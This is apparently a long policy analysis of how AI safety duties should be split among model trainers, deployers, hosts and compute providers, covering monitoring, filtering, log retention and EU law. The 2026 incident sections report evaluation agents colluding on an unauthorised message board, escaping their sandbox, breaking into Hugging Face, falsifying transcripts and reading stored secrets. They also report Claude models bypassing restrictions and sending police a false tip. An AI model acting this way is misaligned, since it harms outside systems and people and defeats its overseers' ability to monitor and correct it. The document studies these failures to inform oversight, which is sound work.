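Caparelli Piochi's paper uses the term "threshold decoupling" for the gap Ord describes. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, well below the EU threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The example is weaker than it looks because DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to teach R1 to reason at length, so R1 is at least as clear an example of more efficient training as of the power of extra inference. The paper suggests that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for a call.

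Safety tests run on a small reasoning budget are a poor guide to a model that customers later run on a large one, a problem called "evaluation staleness". Caparelli Piochi wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget they will offer. This works well when a lab serves its own model, because the lab sets the maximum, but open weights have no maximum. Goemans and colleagues describe a standard that works better for open weights, in which the tester asks what a person with given resources could get out of the model in a given time.

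"Reasoning opacity" means that outside auditors often can't see a model's reasoning steps, and that the steps they can see may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Caparelli Piochi proposed that companies log the full reasoning in high-risk uses and give auditors access on request, but acknowledged that the logs are only valuable if the written reasoning matches the underlying computation, which remains an open research problem.

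Most of this work would still fall on trainers. Caparelli Piochi wants to add the reforms to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which applies to companies that EU law calls model providers. Only the logging clearly depends on whoever runs the servers.

Caparelli Piochi also warns that a single agent task can involve hundreds of calls to the model, and that total inference can far exceed the computing used in training. Inference can exceed training when all of a popular model's users are counted together, but not in a single task. On the estimate in Ruiloba Portilla's study, gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a ten-millionth of the training compute. Even a long and dangerous task can be a negligible part of a host's inference bill.

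### What only a trainer can do

More computation usually makes a model better at what it already tends to do, but it doesn't give the model different aims or teach it to refuse. Those tendencies come mostly from post-training. Ord explained to 80,000 Hours that in this stage the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, be honest and follow instructions. His comparison with an employee also applies here, since giving an employee more time for a report improves the report but doesn't change the employee's character.

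Whoever runs the model inherits the results of this training. A cloud company that serves Claude gets Claude's refusals without doing any work of its own. If the trainer does the job badly, every host gets the same fault, but the trainer can correct it once, in the weights, for every host that installs the new version.

Before releasing a model, a trainer can also test it and try to remove dangerous knowledge from its weights. Only the trainer decides whether to publish those weights. These are the only safeguards when people run a model on their own hardware, so a rule that moved every duty to hosts would leave local use without any.

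However, fine-tuning can remove what a trainer builds into open weights, as Ansari found. Built-in refusals in an open model will stop a casual user but not someone with moderate skill and a bad purpose. Refusals are harder to remove from a closed model, because outsiders can't retrain it unless the lab or its host sells that service. Users still sometimes find prompts that get round the refusals.

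The objection that hosts merely inherit a model's behaviour is therefore strong for closed models and fairly weak for open ones. The trainer of an open-weight model has the most control over it just before release.

### Seeing, stopping and deserving the duty

In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code in a cyber espionage campaign. Goemans and colleagues describe the group's complex scaffold, software that divides a task into parts and directs the model through them. Tests before release could hardly have covered a scaffold that the attackers had not yet built. Anthropic discovered and disrupted the campaign because it was running the model. This is good evidence that some dangers become visible only in use. But Anthropic had also trained the model, so the case doesn't show that the duty belongs with a company other than the developer.

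A host can stop misuse only if it is willing to. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling inference, and found that the technical basis for fifteen was already in commercial use. They work only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capabilities. A dishonest company could, for instance, lie about which model it is running. None was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Giving hosts a duty to stop misuse therefore does little good when the host itself is misusing the model.

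Even an honest host may see only part of the behaviour, because a user can spread a task over several accounts or hosts so that no single request looks suspicious. Hosts and deployers see things that trainers cannot, but they don't see everything that a safety duty might require.

The premise that duties belong with whoever can see and stop the harm has a more basic problem. It would reward trainers for losing control. A lab that serves its own model would have extensive duties. If it published the weights instead, it could no longer see or stop harm, and its duties would disappear just when the risk became hardest to contain. A lab could get a similar result by signing a cloud contract that kept it from seeing any requests.

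The premise needs to cover companies that gave up control as well as companies that have it. A trainer about to publish weights can foresee that nobody will be able to recall them, and it can reasonably owe more care before release because it can do so little afterwards. This doesn't excuse the host, since both companies can have duties if each can prevent the harm at a different time.

Goemans and colleagues also want to share responsibility. They would leave most businesses that build on AI models under existing law, because most such products add no dangerous capability. But if a company turns a model into something much more capable, such as an advanced coding agent, they think it should take at least some responsibility for managing the risk, perhaps with tests and safeguards like the labs'. Most of the authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an obvious interest in sharing its duties.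 Their proposal is still sensible, because the agent's builder knows its tools and scaffold, and the company that trained the model may not.

### Paying for inference without controlling it

Paying for inference gives a company little control over it. A customer who buys OpenAI's most expensive tier pays for a lot of extra reasoning, but OpenAI still decides what the model refuses, which filters check the answers and how much reasoning anyone can buy. When AWS serves Claude, Anthropic bears the cost of the computing, but AWS has much of the control and keeps and reviews the records.

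Payment does bring one power, because whoever sets the spending limit decides how long a model can reason and how many attempts it can make, both of which affect what it can do. A deployer could limit an agent to a few dollars a task, but this would restrict a long mathematical proof as much as an attempt to break into a computer system. The limit would also become less effective over time, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling. On one index of tests, Ruiloba Portilla found that this cost fell by a median of 73-fold a year, much faster than Epoch AI's broader estimate of about 13-fold.

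### The argument in two cases

When a developer runs its own model as a service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, every step of the argument applies reasonably well. Extra reasoning makes the model more capable, some dangers appear only in use, and the host can see and stop many of them. But OpenAI is both the developer and the host, so the duties stay with the same company and only their content changes. OpenAI should test its models at the largest reasoning budgets it sells and keep watching them after release, rather than concentrate on the decision to release.

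A rule that assigned safety duties to whoever receives the spending would put them on the wrong companies. Much of what OpenAI spends on inference goes to the companies that rent it chips, such as Oracle and CoreWeave. Being paid more doesn't make those companies better able to read users' requests or change the model's answers.

The argument is stronger for open-weight hosting. With Composer 2, Moonshot can't watch Cursor's customers or switch off the copies on Fireworks' servers. Its commercial partnership with Cursor may give it legal rights that most trainers of open models lack, but enforcing a contract takes time. Cursor can see what its customers ask for and which tools the model uses, and because it retrained the model, it knows more than Moonshot about how the finished version behaves. Fireworks can stop the servers. Duties to monitor and refuse therefore fit Cursor and Fireworks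 much better than Moonshot.

Cursor and Fireworks still have little control over who uses the original weights. If Fireworks turned away a dangerous customer, that customer could download Kimi K2.5, remove its refusals and run it on rented chips or through a less careful host. Only Moonshot could have prevented this, and only by keeping the weights private.

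## What deployers and model hosts can see and stop

Cursor, as deployer, and Fireworks, as model host, have different powers over the same request to Composer 2. A duty to monitor or refuse requests is only useful if the company that has it is in a position to carry it out.

### Who can do what

| Power | Deployer | Model host |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Everything its own users send, and what its tools do | Every request that reaches its servers, from all its customers |
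| Filtering | Can check text before sending it on and before showing the answer | Can block a request before the model runs, or cut off an answer |
| Tools | Chooses the tools and what they may touch | Controls only the tools it runs itself |
| Spending | Can set a limit for each user or task | Can set a limit for each customer account |
| Logs | Keeps what it chooses, within the law | Keeps what its policy and contracts allow |
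| Suspension | Can close one user's account | Can cut off a deployer, along with all its users |

The deployer sees more of a single task than the model host does. A coding agent may call the model hundreds of times, and between calls the deployer's software runs commands, opens files and visits websites. The host receives only what that software puts into the next request. This usually includes the results of earlier steps, but the host cannot independently check them.

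The host has the better view across customers. If fifty applications suddenly send similar requests for help with break-ins, only the host can notice. But it usually knows its customers only by their accounts and doesn't know who uses their applications. To stop one dangerous user of Cursor's tool, Fireworks would have to ask Cursor to act or cut Cursor off altogether, unless Cursor labels each request with a user's identity.

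Deployers mostly control the tools an agent can use. Of the four vendors that Ansari examined, only OpenAI clearly offers a product for sandboxing, which means running an agent's commands in an isolated environment where they don't affect anything else. Anthropic, Google and AWS mostly advise customers on building their own sandboxes. A careless deployer can therefore connect a well-trained model to tools it should not have, and the host may not find out.

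Hosts also decide how much of a model's reasoning the deployer can read. Anthropic can return the reasoning in full, OpenAI gives customers only summaries, and Google's API returns a coded signature instead of readable text. So an application company that builds on OpenAI's models is less able than OpenAI to notice that an agent is planning something harmful.

Customers don't always know when a host has intervened. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, and at first obscured when this happened. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised after the decision angered AI researchers. Such secrecy makes evasion harder, but it also prevents an honest deployer from correcting a false alarm or investigating a user whose requests set off a real one.

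### Twenty mechanisms, fifteen with a commercial basis

Ansari's classification is the most detailed attempt to work out which of these powers a regulator could rely on. It covers six monitoring mechanisms, which produce evidence about what a model is doing; seven verification mechanisms, which show that the evidence is trustworthy; and seven enforcement mechanisms, which limit what the model does. Ansari studied documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google closely, studied AWS's more briefly, and rated each mechanism on a four-point scale.

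| Rating | Meaning | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially | 15 | Counting the tokens in each request |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration | 2 | Proof that a model ran inside protected hardware |
| Requires R&D | Key components are missing, and may take five to ten years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
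| Speculative | Nobody uses it in production | 1 | Measuring the energy of each request as a check on use |

The top rating means only that a provider sells or runs the basic technology. A regulator might still need much more before relying on it. For example, Ansari counts reporting of capability tests as deployable because vendors offer tools that produce test reports. But no vendor offers results that an outsider can verify cryptographically, so the reliability of the reports depends on the company that writes them.

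Ansari assigned the ratings alone, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. A second rater then independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms and gave the same rating for five. Ansari reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure counts near misses as partial agreement, and kappa was 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally.

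The raters disagreed on two mechanisms in the group of fifteen, signing an agent's tool calls and monitoring a model's reasoning. The second rater placed each one step lower. If the second rater was right, the count falls to thirteen. The other thirteen mechanisms on the list never had a second rating, so fifteen is a reasonable but uncertain estimate.

A more important limit is that the ratings assume a cooperative deployer. Ansari's "deployer" includes the company that serves the model, so this largely means assuming that hosts keep accurate records and run the filters they say they run. Ansari tested the mechanisms against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a highly capable one. Against a deployer with the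 resources of a state, seventeen are inadequate and three give partial protection.

These results are reassuring for a regulator who mainly worries about ordinary criminals using mainstream services, but much less so for someone worried about a foreign government with its own data centre.

### Counting, signing and filtering

Token counting is a simple way to monitor use. The host separately counts the tokens in each request, in the model's reasoning and in its answer. It returns the totals to the customer, uses them for billing and keeps a record. The host can then see, for example, that an account which normally uses 2,000 reasoning tokens per request has started to use 200,000. The count doesn't show whether the model was proving a theorem or planning a break-in. Like a fixed spending limit, a fixed alarm level becomes less effective as models get more efficient.

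An agent's software often has to send the model's earlier reasoning back with the next request. Anthropic's systems use cryptographic signing to verify that no one has altered this reasoning. They attach a signature, a code that an outsider can't forge, and check it when the reasoning returns. Google does something similar, and one of its models rejects requests that lack a required signature.

Signing protects the host against a deployer who edits the record. It gives a regulator less protection, because the regulator has to trust the host to check the signature. A valid signature also can't show that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, or that a command had the effect the record describes.

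Filtering is the most familiar kind of enforcement. A classifier, often a separate model, scores each request or answer for signs of a prohibited use, and the host blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. The four vendors differ in who controls the threshold. AWS sells a filter that customers configure. OpenAI offers a free checking service that customers can call before or after the main model. Google lets customers adjust the thresholds for several categories of harm but keeps some filters fixed, including one for child sexual abuse material. Anthropic runs its filters on its own servers and tells the customer when one has stopped a response.

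Even a very accurate filter for rare dangers produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95 per cent of dangerous requests while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, it catches 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flagged request in a hundred is dangerous. If the host blocks every flagged request, it annoys thousands of legitimate users. If it has employees review them all instead, they read thousands of innocent people's requests.

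Filters also have difficulty detecting motive, since a security engineer and an attacker may send the same text. Ansari rates filters as adequate against only two of the twelve kinds of adversary. They work best against casual misuse and worst when someone can retrain the model or choose a host with no filters.

### When a cloud company resells the model

When a cloud company resells access to a model, it holds most of the host's powers. If a hospital uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the servers, keeps any abuse-monitoring records and can suspend the hospital's account. Anthropic can't log in to the machines. It can withdraw the model or supply a corrected version, but it depends on AWS to install the new version and to report what went wrong with the old one.

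Google's documentation for Claude, as Ansari describes it, sets out a standard 90-day tier of abuse monitoring and a 60-day tier for certain advanced models, including Claude Fable, when a use could be either harmless or dangerous. Customers must agree to special terms for those models, and Google can revoke their access. These records are part of Google's own monitoring, so a customer who wants a full log of its requests and answers has to turn on logging, choose a regional connection that supports it, and store the log in its own database.

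The same request may pass through several companies' safeguards. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests and also applies its own filtering. Google separately runs a classifier for suspected child sexual abuse on images that customers send, and customers can add their own filters. These layers help protect against a single company's mistake, but they make it harder to tell afterwards who should have caught a request that got through.

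Resale also makes suspending a customer less effective. If Anthropic closes a customer's account for misuse, the customer could try to reach the same model through AWS or Google, and neither would necessarily know about the ban. If each host's duty to refuse covers only its own service, hosts would need some way to warn each other about serious abuse, which would create problems if the first host was wrong.

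Some technical safeguards still work when a model is sold through another company. Anthropic's signatures on reasoning, for example, work on Bedrock and Google's service as well as its own. But the technology matters less than the contract, which sets who may read the records, how long they are kept and whether the lab is told about an incident. A law could set minimum terms for these contracts, so that a lab couldn't avoid learning about harm by selling through someone else.

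### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the site that distributes open models. OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents that were supposed to work alone communicated through an unauthorised message board, escaped their test environment and attacked outside systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

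OpenAI was the trainer, host and deployer, so it had every power in the table above, but it still took weeks to act on what its staff and systems had detected. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
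| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board, but they let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident; it later repairs the system and resumes evaluations |
| 11 July | Agents gain access to Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who caused it |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials leads OpenAI to investigate |
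| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks from the first observation to understand what its agents had done. The people who led the response to the July outage did not know the significance of behaviour that another team had noticed in May. OpenAI failed to pass on and act on information as much as it failed to see it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

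Hugging Face was much quicker. The agents broke in over a weekend, and its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, uncovered the intrusion early the following week. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions, and reconstructed in hours a timeline that would usually have taken days. Hugging Face could tell from its logs what had happened, but not which company's model was responsible.

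The investigation inside OpenAI needed different evidence. METR used more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. These records showed the agents' motives as well as their actions, which server logs alone could hardly have done. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked and were less interested in stealing the answers.

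But agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, and some of the relevant communication was missing. The three investigators had six days, far too little time to read everything, so they relied heavily on AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents had meanwhile read 956 stored secrets in the company's own systems, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool. A company that monitors powerful agents needs to keep at least some of its records and alarms where the agents can't reach them.

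OpenAI already had software that checked models' reasoning for misconduct. It covered many training runs and most of the staff's use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software after learning what the agents had done. The warning would also have helped only if someone had stopped the evaluation, and the staff who answered the June alert chose not to stop it.

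The deployer's settings also made a large difference. In tests after the incident, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding computer systems fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the software and system message of its public ChatGPT service, with no change to the models' training. This is strong evidence for giving some responsibility to whoever chooses the instructions and controls, although in this case OpenAI had also trained the models.

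OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning in all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which sufficiently capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a rule would have been more useful in June than another alert, because staff would have known in advance what to do if nobody was sure whether an alarm was real.

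### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts. The search began on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, according to a letter from members of Congress that Rep. Casar's office published. In the letter, the members complain that an incident from April had gone undetected for about three months.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had entered outside systems during security evaluations. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, earlier incident from January. Staff found it in August, about seven months after it happened, while collecting records for METR.

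Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is a sensible way to search records on that scale, but it depends on someone having kept the transcripts and knowing what to look for.

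Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a set of less serious cases. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to United States government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

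On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Hugging Face had its own security team to discover an intrusion, but someone who receives a single false web form is unlikely to work out that an AI model sent it. In such cases, only the company that ran the model can explain what happened.

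Anthropic has since made two changes that reduce its dependence on old transcripts. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for internal evaluations. Anthropic also built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

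Another gap appeared in the platforms Anthropic uses to collect feedback from contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had not considered these platforms a source of risk. It later raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". In a separate failure on the same platforms, a few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work, and this access remained possible for several weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem through an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

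These failures happened in evaluations, in internal use and on contractors' platforms, where the companies had fewer safeguards than in the products they sold. A duty to monitor only customer traffic would have missed all of them. The failures also show that a host with good technology and strong incentives to protect its reputation may still fail to check for problems, a risk beyond the dishonest hosts Ansari warns about. A useful duty would specify which activities a company must monitor, who can stop them and how soon it must tell the people affected.

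### The privacy cost of reading requests

Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy much more than monitoring training runs, because people put medical histories, unpublished research and company secrets into AI models. AWS's data-sharing terms for Bedrock, for example, drew privacy objections.

Hosts have responded by offering different levels of retention. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. With approval, a customer can have its content excluded from those logs or choose zero data retention. Under such an arrangement, a host can still filter requests as they arrive, but it can't go back and investigate them, for example when several harmless-looking requests turn out to be parts of one attack.

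How long records are kept matters a great deal when incidents are discovered late. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the records of its January and April incidents long before it started looking. Those transcripts came from the company's own evaluations, so keeping them did not reduce customers' privacy. Lawmakers could reasonably require long retention for records of a lab's evaluations and internal agents, since these are the least sensitive to keep and contained the worst failures of 2026. They could require much shorter retention for customers' conversations.

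A host can make monitoring customer traffic less intrusive by scanning all of it automatically and keeping only what the scan flags. AWS already does something like this with suspicious traffic to OpenAI's models. But most of the requests a host keeps will come from innocent people, as the earlier filter example shows. Restricting who can read flagged requests, and recording each time they do, would make this more tolerable. It would still not satisfy a law firm or hospital that is not allowed to share its clients' data with anyone.

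Such customers can run an open model themselves, and heavy monitoring gives them more reason to do so. Hugging Face did this while responding to an attack. It first tried to use commercial models to analyse the logs, but their filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials in it, from leaving the company.

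A duty to monitor and refuse pushes users towards arrangements that no host can watch, whether they have a good reason to avoid the commercial hosts, as Hugging Face did, or are criminals with similar material. The answer is probably to keep the filters, which stop many less determined people, but give verified defenders a quick way past them. Those defenders would have to share more information about themselves in exchange for fewer refusals. Compute providers face a similar choice about checking the customers who rent their chips.

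### What EU law requires of deployers and modifiers

The main duties that the EU's AI Act places on deployers apply to those using high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or assessing credit. Under Article 26, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control them.

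These rules resemble the duty to monitor that the 2026 episodes suggest, but they cover few of the relevant uses. A coding assistant is not ordinarily a high-risk system, even if somebody could use it to prepare a break-in. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

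The Act also puts duties in unexpected places. It treats Cursor as a provider and the businesses that buy its tool as deployers. It has no separate category for model hosts, so Fireworks has duties under the Act only if it fits one of the listed roles, even though it can stop the servers.

Someone who modifies AI can become a provider in two ways. Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, puts its own name on one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For general-purpose models, the Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the one-third test for training compute. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification. The modifier might have to add information about new training data to the original documentation.

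That test probably covers Composer 2 but misses the most worrying modifications. Removing an open model's refusals takes far less than a third of the original computation, yet it may matter more to public safety than months of training that make the model better at writing software.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes counting fine-tuning towards a training-compute threshold once it exceeds 15 per cent of the computation used to train the model. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²⁴, or 22 per cent. If the EU applied the proposal, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ would cross its threshold for systemic risk. Under the one-third test, the company would not become a provider. The 15 per cent figure covers more large modifications than the one-third test does, but it still misses the removal of refusals, which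 takes little compute.

### Whether to regulate modifiers directly

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams et al., 2025) considers whether the law should impose safety duties directly on companies that modify other people's models. The argument for doing so is that these companies can make a model more capable or weaken its safeguards, so the original trainer's precautions may no longer be enough. The trainer may not know that the modified version exists.

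But there are many modifiers, they do very different things, and their number is growing quickly. Regulators would struggle to supervise them all, and paperwork that a large lab can handle might stop a small company from releasing anything. Williams and colleagues therefore consider alternatives, such as requiring trainers to limit what others can modify, clarifying liability law or issuing voluntary guidance. They expect rules on trainers to be necessary, and think direct rules on modifiers may also be justified where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

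Requiring trainers to limit modifications works quite well for closed models, because a lab that sells fine-tuning can inspect the data and test the resulting model. The same requirement does little for open-weight models, so the case for direct duties is strongest in open-weight hosting.

Whether such duties would work depends on what triggers them. Williams and colleagues find that a company's revenue or number of employees is fairly easy to measure but a poor guide to risk. The amount of computation used for a modification is also easy to measure, but it misses changes to safeguards that need little computation, and a company can stay just under the limit. Both triggers would probably cover Cursor but miss an anonymous developer who publishes a version of the same model that refuses no requests.

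A better trigger would depend on how the modification changed the model. The modifier, or the host that serves the new model, could run the same safety tests on the original and modified versions and compare the results. If the new version had dangerous new abilities or refused far fewer harmful requests, further duties would apply. Fireworks could require such a test before putting any modified model on its servers, without reading any customer's requests. The tests would cost money and would sometimes miss a problem, and a modifier who distributed the weights for local use could avoid them.

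## What compute providers can see and stop

The chips that run Composer 2 may belong to a company that has no dealings with Cursor and has never examined the model. Whether such a compute provider should have safety duties depends on how much a regulator can do with records of who rents the chips and how heavily the chips are used.

### Four roles

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers should act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators, much as banks do in combating money laundering. They give providers four roles.

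| Role | Example of an action | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Guard the data centre and keep one customer's systems separate from another's | Good against opportunistic thieves, poor against states |
| Record keeper | Keep a record of how many chips each customer rented and for how long | Already common |
| Verifier | Check a customer's claim that it trained several small models and no large one | Likely for large jobs, but not for details of code or data |
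| Enforcer | Refuse chips for a large training run until the developer shows that it has notified the government | Easy for a whole account, but not for a single model |

Growth in inference makes compute providers' role as securers more important. A lab can train a model at one site, but to serve millions of customers it usually has to copy the weights to many machines, and a thief needs only one copy. Heim and colleagues think that ordinary precautions by provider and customer together stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. They suggest that the law could require stronger security for frontier models, as American law already does for health and defence data. Securing models is probably the least controversial duty for a compute provider, because it requires no knowledge of what users do.

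The enforcer's role is blunter because a provider can't pick out a dangerous model among a customer's jobs without looking at the customer's code or data. It can reduce the customer's capacity while it asks questions, or close the account. These powers are most useful against a host that ignores a regulator's order, since the host's own filters and logs work only if it cooperates, while the provider can switch off the machines without the host's help.

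### Estimating the size and type of a job

Billing records are the starting point. The provider knows the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours of use, so it can estimate the computation that a customer performed:

computation = number of chips × peak speed × time × share of peak speed achieved

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A customer that rents 40,000 of them for 90 days and runs them at 34 per cent of peak speed performs about 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the training threshold in California and New York. (Heim and colleagues say this would take around 60,000 chips, but on their own assumptions 60,000 would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.) The estimate is an upper limit for any single job, since the customer may have divided the chips among several jobs or left some idle.

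Other measurements make the estimate more precise. Counters inside each chip record how many instructions it has carried out. Power meters show when the chips are working, although electricity use is not strictly proportional to computation. Providers already collect much of this information to send bills and find faulty equipment.

The provider can then look for patterns that distinguish training from inference.

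| Evidence | Large training run | Inference for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Thousands of linked chips for weeks or months | Any number of chips, often changing with demand |
| Power | High and fairly steady | Rises and falls as users come and go |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy and regular across the whole cluster | Mostly within the small group of chips that runs each copy |
| Traffic with the internet | Little during the run | A constant flow of requests and answers |

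The training pattern comes from Heim and colleagues' description of frontier training in 2024. The inference pattern follows from hosts running many copies of a model to answer separate requests.

There is some evidence that software can recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite a Massachusetts Institute of Technology data set of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Classifiers trained on it distinguished ten types of model with 95 per cent accuracy. But researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Recognising a type of model is also a different task from telling training from inference. A 5 per cent error rate would mean 100 mistakes in every 2,000 jobs, which is a lot if each mistake leads to a false report to a regulator.

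Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that customers with enough chips for frontier work declare what they plan to run. The provider would compare the declaration with its measurements and investigate if they didn't match. A customer could disguise a job by changing how its chips communicate, but the job would probably run more slowly, which is expensive at this scale.

Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because much of it is inference. When Fireworks ran the practice attempts for Composer 2, the main outward sign of training was probably the new set of weights that arrived after every step. A classifier built to recognise the first phase of training could miss a growing share of the computation labs use to improve models.

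### What the measurements leave out

Even perfect measurements of computation and electricity would not reveal what users ask. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) puts the computation needed to run a model at about two operations per weight for every token, plus an amount that depends on the model's design and the length of the text. The meaning of the text does not affect this total, so a model uses about the same computation and electricity for a thousand-token answer about a poem as for one about a nerve agent.

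To tell them apart, the provider would have to read the data. Customers can encrypt what they store and what they send over the network, but the chips ordinarily have to work on decrypted data, which someone who controls the machine could in principle copy. Providers promise not to look at customers' data without permission unless they need to do so to keep the equipment running or the law compels them. Heim and colleagues consider routine access unacceptable.

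Confidential computing would make such access much harder. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which hides code and data even from the company that owns the machine. The provider would still know how many chips the customer used and how much electricity they drew. But if a court ordered it to hand over the requests, it might have no readable copy of them.

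The same technology can also help a regulator. The protected hardware can produce a signed statement about the software it is running and keep everything else secret. A host could use this to prove that it runs the version of a model that passed a safety test, without showing any requests to the provider or the regulator. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use, and Ansari's later survey estimated that proving a model ran inside protected hardware was two to three years away. A signed statement that a filter is switched on would also not show how often the filter fails.

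### Know-your-customer checks

A provider can learn who a customer is even if it can't learn what the customer asks. Banks have to do this under know-your-customer rules, which require them to verify identities, keep records and question suspicious transactions. For riskier customers, banks may have to find out who ultimately owns a company, and sometimes commission an intelligence report on the owner.

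Egan and Heim proposed a similar scheme for computing in 2023. As Heim and colleagues describe it, the checks would apply to customers who want enough computing power to train a frontier model. Few customers need that much, so a provider could investigate each one thoroughly and leave everyone else alone. The scheme would also be easier to supervise because far fewer companies can supply that much computing power than there are banks.

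The banking model suits large training runs much better than it suits inference. A bank can see the amount and recipient of each payment, while a compute provider sees only how much computing a customer has used. That customer is often a host, such as Fireworks, with thousands of customers of its own. Checking who owns Fireworks would tell the provider nothing about a criminal who uses a model on Fireworks' servers. To find that person, Fireworks would have to check its own customers too. Any threshold high enough to exempt small businesses would also exempt a criminal who needs only one server.

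In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all foreign customers, however little computing they used, and to report any who trained very large models. According to Heim and colleagues, critics said that universal checks would do little against cyber attacks, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive. The reporting requirement came from the executive order with the 10²⁶ threshold, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Since then, the most important American measures on rented computing have come through export controls.

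### American controls on remote access

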